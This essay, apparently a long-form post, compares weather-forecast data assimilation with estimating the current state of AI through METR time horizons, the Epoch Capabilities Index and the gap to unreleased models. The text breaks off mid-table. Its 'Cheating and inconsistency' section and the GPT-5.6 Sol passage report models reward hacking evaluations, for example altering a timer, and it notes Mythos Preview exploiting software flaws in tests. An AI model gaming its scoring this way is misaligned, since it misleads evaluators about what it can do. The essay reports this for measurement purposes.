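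This correction can go wrong because the first guess can be biased too. Suppose the model's stratosphere drifts until it is 0.5 °C too warm. The satellite will then read 0.5 °C colder than the first guess, the correction will add 0.5 °C to the satellite data, and the corrected data will seem to confirm the model. To avoid this, meteorologists need some measurements that they do not adjust to fit the model. Radiosondes are well suited to this because they measure temperature with a thermometer in the air, so it doesn't have to be calculated from radiation. One approach is to estimate the satellite bias only near balloon stations, where the first guess is most reliable.

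Balloons are therefore more useful than one would expect from their numbers. Simmons reports that ERA-40 had 20% fewer radiosonde soundings for March 1997 than for March 1958, although the later instruments were more accurate. *Global observations and forecast skill* (Bengtsson, Hodges and Froude, 2005) concludes that even an observing system built almost entirely on satellites would need balloons to calibrate the satellites.

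### Taking observations away

The most direct way to measure the value of a type of observation is a *data-withholding experiment*, in which researchers rerun past forecasts without it. Bengtsson and colleagues withheld whole networks, using the ERA-40 system to make four sets of analyses. One set used only surface observations, roughly what existed before 1950. Another added balloons and aircraft, like the network of 1950 to 1979. A third used satellites and surface pressure readings, and the control used everything except humidity data. They ran a seven-day forecast from every six-hourly analysis in three seasons, which gave 360 forecasts per season for each network.

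| Observations used | Northern Hemisphere | Southern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Surface, balloons and aircraft | Loses about 6 hours | Starts as wrong as a 3.5-day forecast |
| Satellites and surface pressure | Loses about 24 hours | Loses about 12 hours |
| Surface only | Starts as wrong as a 6-day forecast | Almost no skill |

*Loss of forecast range compared with the control, winter of 1990–91.*

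In the north, either balloons or satellites alone would give fairly good forecasts. In the south, forecasting without satellites is close to impossible, and by the winter of 2000–01 practically all of the skill there came from them. The surface-only result is probably a little too pessimistic, because the researchers did not adjust the first-guess error statistics for such a thin network. The satellite result is probably too optimistic, because the satellite data would already have included corrections that relied on balloons.

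Bengtsson and colleagues also found that the reference used to score a forecast can hide errors in its starting state. Centres normally score a forecast against their own later analysis. Where there are few observations, that analysis is mostly the model's own first guess, so the forecast agrees with the analysis even when both are wrong. With no observations at all, the forecast would score perfectly. When the researchers scored the southern forecasts made without satellites against the control's analyses, the starting error was larger than the two-day error measured against the forecasts' own analyses. Old forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were therefore probably worse than the records suggest, and forecasts there have probably improved more since then than the records show.

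The same thing could happen with forecasts of AI. A forecaster who starts from released models and later checks the forecast against released models will never see an error caused by leaving out unreleased ones.

Much of Australia's weather arrives from the ocean, so its meteorologists had a practical reason to measure the value of satellites. In *An Analysis of the Benefit of Earth Observations from Space*, Le Marshall, Lee and colleagues (2014) found that satellite data extended high-quality forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere by two and a half to three days. They also report that, in a study using the American and Australian forecasting systems, satellite data made these forecasts last four times as long. If both figures describe the same kind of forecast, satellites extended high-quality forecasts from roughly one day to four.

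*Recent upgrades to the Bureau of Meteorology ACCESS NWP system*, a poster by Tingwell, Baordo and colleagues from the Australian bureau, gives a larger loss from withholding satellite data, about three and a half days in the south and half a day in the north. The researchers scored forecasts of sea-level pressure against the control run's analyses, which gives the control some advantage at short range. Even so, satellites added several days of forecast skill in the south in all of these experiments, and Bengtsson and colleagues got a similar figure with a different system.

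An experiment in the 2022 Antarctic winter went in the other direction by adding observations. Bromwich and colleagues describe seven periods of 5 to 10 days in which 24 stations run by 14 countries launched about 1,100 extra radiosondes, more than doubling their usual number. Researchers then made pairs of forecasts, one from the routine observations (including satellite radiances) and one that also used data from the extra radiosondes.

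In July 2022, for example, a storm formed off the coast east of the French station Dumont d'Urville. The 60-hour forecast made its central pressure too low by up to 13 hPa without the extra balloons and by up to 6 hPa with them. This is only one storm, and the researchers were still analysing the other periods. The errors were measured against ERA5, which probably used many of the same extra balloons, so the second forecast may look slightly more accurate than it was. Still, the result suggests that a few balloons can help fill gaps left by satellites.

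### Giving each observation its share

Withholding experiments take a lot of computing because each one reruns the whole system for weeks or months. *Forecast sensitivity to observations*, a method that needs less computing, estimates the contribution of every observation at once.

The centre takes two forecasts for the same time tomorrow. One starts from the analysis and the other starts from the first guess, which has not yet used the latest observations. It scores both against a later analysis, and the difference in their errors is the combined effect of the latest observations. An adjoint, the program that 4D-Var uses to work backwards through the model, then splits this difference among them:

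$$\delta e \approx (y - H(x_b))^T K^T g.$$

Here $\delta e$ is the change in forecast error, and $g$ is the change in forecast error per unit change in the starting state. The other symbols are the same as in the analysis formula. A negative $\delta e$ means that the observations reduced the forecast error.

In the earlier example, a thermometer that read 3 °C below the first guess lowered the estimated temperature by 2.4 °C at the airport and by 1.92 °C in the town. Suppose that each extra degree in the starting state adds 0.5 units to tomorrow's forecast error if it is at the airport and 0.25 units if it is in the town. The reading then contributes −2.4 × 0.5 − 1.92 × 0.25 = −1.68 to the error, a reduction of 1.68 units. Adding up the contributions of all an instrument's readings gives the value of that instrument.

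Tingwell and colleagues report early results from the Australian system, in which the largest reductions in 24-hour forecast error came from IASI, an infrared instrument on European satellites, and ATOVS, a group of microwave and infrared instruments on American and European ones. Two newer American instruments also made a significant difference.

The credits do not show what would happen if an instrument disappeared. For example, an airport might have two identical thermometers, each with a typical error of 1 °C, while the first guess of its temperature has a typical error of 2 °C. Using both thermometers reduces the squared error from 4 to 0.44, and the method credits each with half of the reduction, or 1.78. But if one breaks, the squared error only rises to 0.8, because the other provides nearly the same information. Withholding experiments understate the thermometers' combined value,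 because removing each one in turn makes both look nearly worthless, although removing both would return the squared error to 4.

The method has other limits. It assumes that small changes in the starting state have proportional effects, which is reasonable only for forecasts of about a day. The later analysis that it uses as the truth also contains errors. And it measures the effect of only one round of observations, whereas a withholding experiment lets the first guess get worse from cycle to cycle, as it would if the satellite had failed.

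### Better starting states or better models?

The starting states of forecasts clearly improved. Simmons compared ECMWF's analyses of the 500 hPa height with the Met Office's. For the southern winter, the typical difference fell from 29.7 metres in 1998 to 10.7 metres in 2003. The two centres could have agreed because their systems shared the same faults, but then their short-range forecast errors would also have been closely correlated, and they were not. Simmons estimated the error of ECMWF's analyses at 4 to 5 metres by then, about half the error of a single balloon measurement.

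Forecast models improved over the same period, and researchers have tried to split the credit. One method fits a simple curve to how forecast errors grow with time. In a common form, the error $E$ follows

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = (\alpha E + \beta)\left(1 - \frac{E}{E_\infty}\right).$$

The term $\alpha E$ is the growth of existing errors, $\beta$ is the new error the model adds, and $E_\infty$ is the error level at which the forecast is no better than a random map for the season. A smaller error at time zero suggests a better starting state, and a smaller $\beta$ suggests a better model.

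Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, applied such a curve to 30 years of ECMWF forecasts and used ERA-Interim, a rerun with a fixed system, to measure the effect of having more observations. They concluded that model improvements contributed most, that better starting states contributed a lot around 2000, and that new observations contributed less. The whole rerun falls within the satellite era, so it could not measure what the first satellites added.

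A fuller paper by the same two researchers that year found instead that the two had made similar contributions over several decades, with the fastest improvement between 1995 and 2005, according to Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations*. *Status and Prospects for Numerical Weather Prediction* (Hollingsworth, Viterbo and Simmons, 2002) also listed better data and better assimilation among several developments that helped "in equal measure".

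The 2019 paper used a more direct test. Magnusson and colleagues ran an American model from the analyses of both ECMWF and the American weather service, and compared the results with each centre's own forecasts. They did this for every fifth day over a year and scored all the forecasts against the Met Office's analyses to avoid favouring either centre. Five to seven days ahead, the American model starting from ECMWF's analysis was about as accurate as ECMWF's own forecast in both hemispheres. Both forecasts were significantly better than those that started from the American analysis. The choice of model mattered more for systematic errors, such as a tendency to make the pressure pattern too low on average.

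The causes of the bad days differed by region. Over Europe and the south-eastern Pacific, forecasts that started from the same state tended to fail together. Over the United States, forecasts that used the same model tended to fail together, probably because the models treat the drag of the Rocky Mountains differently.

This test compares two centres in one year, so it doesn't establish what caused decades of improvement. It also treats each analysis as separate from the centre's model, although the model helped to produce it. In ERA-40, the mean-square correction at each cycle was typically no more than a tenth of the mean-square change the model had made in the previous six hours. A better model therefore gives a better first guess and so a better analysis, but the swap counts all of that improvement as part of the starting state.

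In ECMWF's trials, upgrades between 1997 and 2000 cut the southern error by 9.1 metres. Upgrades to the assimilation or the observations alone accounted for 3.8 metres of that, and an upgrade to the model alone for 0.4. The other 4.9 came from upgrades that combined both kinds of change.

It is also hard to separate the effects of the changes made in more recent upgrades. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier say that ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade improved its ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011. The upgrade introduced a new way of representing uncertainty in the model, and with it ECMWF also began using near-surface temperature readings in 4D-Var.

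As ECMWF's model became more realistic, small errors in its forecasts grew faster, as they do in the real atmosphere. Simmons and Hollingsworth found that errors in Southern Hemisphere forecasts were now doubling about as fast as those in northern ones. But the one-day forecast error had fallen so much that southern forecasts still improved at every range out to ten days.

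## What is the present state of AI, and how well are released models measured?

The equations of motion determine which quantities belong in the state of the atmosphere. Nobody has equations like that for AI, so a forecaster has to choose what to include in its state. One reasonable list has five quantities.

| Quantity | What outsiders have | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the best released model | Direct measurements | Anyone can test it |
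| Ability of the best unreleased model | Mostly hidden | Its developer chooses what to disclose |
| Training compute | Mostly inferred | Developers do not always publish it |
| Algorithmic progress | Inferred | It comes from comparing the compute of equally good models |
| AI-driven speed-up | Mostly hidden | The evidence is inside the developers |

The *AI-driven speed-up* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve because developers use AI in their research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied it at the AI company Anthropic with unusually good access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers.

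More measurements of one quantity do not always reveal the others. In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft, a system is *observable* if you can work out its full state from its outputs over time. Kálmán introduced the idea at about the same time as his filter.

A simple model of AI progress fails this test. Suppose ability rises in step with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If we count in doublings, ability $a$ grows each year by the growth in compute, $c$, plus the growth from algorithms, $g$:

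$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ c \\ g \end{pmatrix}_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a \\ c \\ g \end{pmatrix}_{t}$$

Outsiders observe only $a$. The table below shows how much each unknown contributes to the ability they observe at three times: now, in one year and in two years.

| | $a$ | $c$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In one year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
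| In two years | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The system is observable only if the three columns are independent. The last two are identical, however many years of data come in, so the system is not observable. If compute grows by three doublings a year and algorithms add one, ability follows the same path as if compute grew by one and algorithms added three. The difference matters for a forecast, because if developers stopped increasing their compute, growth would fall from four doublings a year to one in the first case and only to three in the second.

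Data assimilation would still produce an answer, but the answer would depend on the assumed errors. For example, the first guess might be that compute contributes two doublings a year, with a typical error of 0.5, and algorithms contribute one, with a typical error of 1. If ability actually grows by exactly four doublings a year, the method must divide the extra doubling between them. It adds 0.2 to compute and 0.8 to algorithms, because the compute guess has the smaller assumed error. Each estimate is then typically off by 0.45, and further measurements of ability will not reduce that error. An accurate measurement of compute growth would determine both contributions, because algorithms must account for the rest of the four doublings.

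### How METR measures a time horizon

Outsiders can see released models better than any other part of the present state of AI. The best-known measure of these models is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

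METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. It pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task about six times, with tools and a limit on how much text it can produce.

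METR fits a curve to the results. The probability that a model succeeds at a task of length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon on the same curve is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, so the curve of success rate against task length is quite flat. The predicted success rate is 60% on six-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. An error of ten percentage points in the success rate on long tasks would therefore change the time horizon by a factor of two.

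The hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

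### Running out of long tasks

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 already had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At METR's latest estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the ends of that interval are about 13 months of progress apart.

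The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. To locate the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its expanded suite.

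In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher recalculated the figure for Opus 4.6 using several other reasonable methods.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Allow for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
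| Use only private tasks and allow for errors in their lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks wrong, because the model gets a lower score for doing better. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which would be almost impossible under a steep curve. The fitted curve is therefore flatter and falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR had already corrected a related mistake in early March, a statistical penalty that flattened every curve. That correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

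The private-task figure shows how much the measurement depends on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including five machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. It succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The researcher concluded that the high scores were probably real and that the result illustrates how noisy the measure is.

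The task lengths also have large errors. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. As in any noisy ranking, the tasks rated longest are more likely to be overestimates, which raises the time horizons of the best models. The size of this effect is very uncertain.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Replacing the task suite is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and probably cost more than a million dollars.

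METR introduced new, harder tasks in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the estimated doubling time was about 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. They were also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but they still clearly trailed people on some of these. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

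The measured time horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, which is little more than one doubling in nine months. At 3.6 months per doubling, there should have been two and a half. Either the 12 hours was too high, as most of METR's alternative calculations suggest, or the new tasks are harder for models than their length implies. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so a forecaster who plots them on one line will get the growth rate wrong. For the same reason, it is hard to say whether Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was better than her March guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

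Within one task suite, the trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts. Counting people's failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47%. At the current rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an error of that size is tolerable in a five-year forecast but large in a forecast of next spring. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest.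 METR has not published the data needed to check this.

The measurements also arrive late. A time horizon evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR has skipped some notable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR (2026) published its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, nearly seven weeks after reaching them. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and the model's performance on one task.

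### Cheating and inconsistency

A model sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, which is known as *reward hacking*. For example, a model asked to speed up a program might change the timer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score.

Cheating is harder to detect on longer tasks, since a run contains more steps to check and more chances to cheat. Because the curve is flat, reviewers' mistakes also have a large effect on the measured time horizon. If a tenth of the runs on tasks of 6 to 12 hours were undetected cheats, a model with a measured horizon of 12 hours would have a true horizon of about six hours. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a legitimate shortcut.

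A high average score can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 97% of the time, and its errors on repeated tries are unrelated. It will then get the question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86). A benchmark that scores single tries doesn't show this lower figure, which matters to someone who needs the model to be right every time.

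Time horizons have the same weakness. METR does not report a 99% time horizon, because estimating one would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. People who want to let an AI agent work unsupervised would probably find the 99% figure more useful than the 50% one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different approach, and combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Its method resembles those used to grade students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has an ability $\theta_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and the expected score is

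$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(\theta_m - D_b)}},$$

where $\alpha_b$ is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce the table of known scores.

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an $\alpha_b$ of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 73%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160, it should score 27%. This lets Epoch AI compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they did take. But a new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the estimated abilities of older models that have not changed.

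The index also has an observability problem. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores the same, so the data don't determine where zero is. Stretching the scale also leaves them the same if the $\alpha_b$ values shrink to match. Epoch AI therefore had to fix the scale by convention, originally by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Like the time horizon, the index is least reliable at the top. On a benchmark with an $\alpha_b$ of 0.1, going from 50% to 53% corresponds to about 1.2 points of ability, while going from 95% to 98% corresponds to about 9.5. Errors in a few questions therefore matter about eight times as much once a benchmark is nearly solved. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, an excellent model and a perfect one will both score about 98%, and only harder benchmarks can separate them.

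### What is the unit of ability?

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can show how fast AI is improving. He maintains that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A small increase in a benchmark score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. He points out that any success rate above zero at a task such as making scientific breakthroughs would transform the world, and raising it further would matter much less. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not whether this year's improvement was larger than last year's.

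This would also undermine data assimilation, because the size of a correction makes sense only if a difference of one unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

The time horizon is measured in real units, such as hours, but tasks do not get harder for AI models at a steady rate as they get longer for people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, and rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time almost everywhere else. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the 2-to-30-minute range will overstate how fast models improved within it.

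Cotra raises a different problem with very long tasks. A team can divide a month-long project into parts, but can't usefully split up the debugging of one error. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could also complete projects of any length, and their time horizon would jump towards infinity without a matching jump in ability. Cotra doubts that long projects can be fully divided this way, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Her colleague Tom has suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

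These objections don't rule out forecasts in an instrument's own units. A forecaster can predict METR's next time-horizon measurement from its earlier ones, and check the prediction, without knowing what an hour of time horizon corresponds to in practice. The difficulty arises when the forecaster uses the measurements to predict something else, such as when AI will do a particular job.

### Critics of the METR graph

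Much of the criticism is about that step. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR agrees that the graph does not show this. Its tasks come mostly from computing and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and an employee who already knows the project would be faster. In METR's follow-up work, AI agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons were very different.

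*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark figures with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates the METR time horizons of recent models by converting their ECI scores. At 80% success, the converted figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimate for the best model on 1 September is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times as long as Google's. This implies internal time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

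The largest of these ratios comes more from the conversion than from METR's measurements. Naam's 26.7 hours is at 80% success, but METR's November report found that the best public models reach about 27 hours only at 50%. For Opus 4.6, the 80% time horizon was about a tenth of the 50% one. If that ratio still holds, METR's 80% figure would be about 2.7 hours, which is about 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

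A thirteenfold gap is still large. Part of it may arise because staff can give an AI agent work that nobody could have finished, which Naam lists among the objections to his argument. But the rest fits METR's finding that AI agents do worse on messier work and under stricter judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

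The apparent speed of progress also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking makes these fields easy to test and well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The abilities that outsiders measure best are therefore probably the ones that have improved fastest.

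## How far ahead of the public are unreleased models?

Nearly all of METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's scores describe released models. To estimate the ability of the best unreleased model, a forecaster has to add an estimate of how far it is ahead of the released ones. This is like estimating a town's temperature from the thermometer at its airport, with few readings from the town itself to check the estimate.

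One way to express the gap is as a *lag*, the number of months before the public gets a model as good as the best unreleased one. If ability doubles every $d$ months and the lag is $L$ months, the unreleased model is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best unreleased model's time horizon would be about 1.5 times the best public one's if public models lag by two months, and about 3.2 times if they lag by six. The best public time horizon is about 27 hours, so the best unreleased one would be about 40 hours with a two-month lag and about 86 hours with a six-month lag.

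| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |

*How many times ahead the best unreleased model is.*

A forecaster who assumes a lag of four months when it is really two or six will be wrong about the unreleased model by a factor of about 1.5, which is less than the uncertainty in METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6. But ignoring the lag always makes the estimate too low, whereas measurement errors can go in either direction.

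### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented gap opened in early 2026, when Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review beforehand, which it had never done before, because it worried that the model could damage its internal systems. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not release it to the public.

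Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it aimed to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

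Mythos Preview falls between released and unreleased, because some outsiders could use it but the public could not. Anthropic called it unreleased, which is the more useful label for a forecaster because independent researchers could not simply sign up and test it. Access has since become more graded, and from October, security professionals who qualified could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocked requests.

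Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Anthropic's Mythos Preview the first model other than OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer at first withheld from the public. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as a general precaution, without knowing what harm it might do, whereas Anthropic had specific evidence of what Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic also said that its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, so outsiders could not have predicted it by reading them.

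Developers rarely publish the date on which staff start using a model, so there are only a few intervals to compare.

| Model | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Start of OpenAI's safety work before release | Public release | 6 months |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Restricted access, 7 April | 6 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 15 weeks |
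| Mythos 5.2 | METR reaches its conclusions about the model | Announcement, 9 November 2026 | Nearly 7 weeks |

These are only the documented cases, so they may not be typical. The dates also measure slightly different things. Staff used an early version of Mythos Preview in February, and Anthropic kept improving it, so the model that partners received in April was probably better.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a different set of benchmarks that includes internal ones. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.7 points a year, so the eight-point gain is about six months of progress, though Opus 4.6 had come out only two months earlier.

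The eight months in the article's title come from a second calculation. Anthropic estimated that its trend had become 4.28 times as steep since Opus 4.6, and two months at that pace equal about 8.6 months at the old one. But the steeper trend would add about 11 points in two months, not eight points, so the two calculations disagree. The six-month estimate follows more directly from the scores. Even that may be too high if Anthropic's models do especially well on its own benchmarks, which the article raises as a possibility.

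Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which the public could use, nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about where the old trend predicted, which was about three points above Opus 4.6. That left it about five points behind Mythos Preview, or roughly four months of progress.

### METR's comparison

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering 16 February to 16 March, compared public and internal models more directly. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* summarises the comparison.

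| | Best public models | Best internal models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | About 12 hours (5 to 61) | 16 hours or more |
| 80% time horizon | About 1.5 hours (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) | 3 to 4 hours |

The internal figures are METR's judgement of what was likely.

The two rows give different gaps. At 50% success, internal models were at least 1.3 times ahead, or about a month and a half of progress at the current doubling time. But only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or more, so METR could not tell how far past 16 hours the internal models were. At 80% success, where the suite has many more tasks of the right length, the internal models were 2 to 2.7 times ahead, or about three and a half to five months of progress.

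The public figures seem to come from two different models. The 12 hours at 50% success matches Opus 4.6, whose 80% time horizon was only 70 minutes. The hour and a half at 80% matches Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 50% time horizon was only 6.4 hours. METR estimated 17.4 hours and 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, about 1.5 times Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50% success and 2.7 times at 80%. The confidence intervals overlap at both levels. But both models attempted the same tasks, so an error in a task's estimated length affects both models' figures in much the same way, and the ratio between them is probably more accurate than either figure.

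Converting a gap on one measure into a gap on another is risky. Forecasting AI Futures converted the jump on Anthropic's index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which gave an estimate of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. METR measured about a fifth of that, and the top of its confidence interval was 55 hours. METR's suite can't reliably measure time horizons this long, so 87 hours is possible, but METR's data don't support it.

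METR's measurement also reached the public late. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested the early Mythos Preview during a limited period in March. METR added the result to its chart on 8 May. It publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and it has an estimate it can defend, and it warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In April, the longest time horizon on the chart was 12 hours, although METR had already measured a longer one.

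Evaluators with access to an unreleased model may still be unable to measure it reliably. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if runs with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at the current rate. METR does not consider any of the three figures reliable.

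### A written estimate of the present

Forecasters usually publish predictions about the future without stating their beliefs about the present. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote his down in *My picture of the present in AI* at the start of April 2026. He described it as a scenario forecast for the present, which was "already uncertain", and gave his best guesses mostly without arguing for them.

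Greenblatt thought the 50% time horizon had become too unreliable to use, so he estimated the 80% horizon instead. He put it at a bit over an hour for the best public models and a bit under two hours for the best internal ones. Mythos Preview had not been announced yet, but he knew that Anthropic was developing a model called Mythos and that OpenAI was developing one called Spud.

Anthropic's announcement came within days. Asked in the comments under *My picture of the present in AI* how it had changed his estimates, Greenblatt first replied that they already accounted for Mythos, then looked again and decided that they did not. He now thought Mythos Preview was about eight months of progress beyond Opus 4.6, of which benchmarks captured about six. He believed he would have guessed five to nine months if asked earlier, but he told readers to discount this because he had not written it down.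 His mistake was publishing numbers that were too low for a model that far ahead.

| | Public models | Internal models |
|---|---|---|
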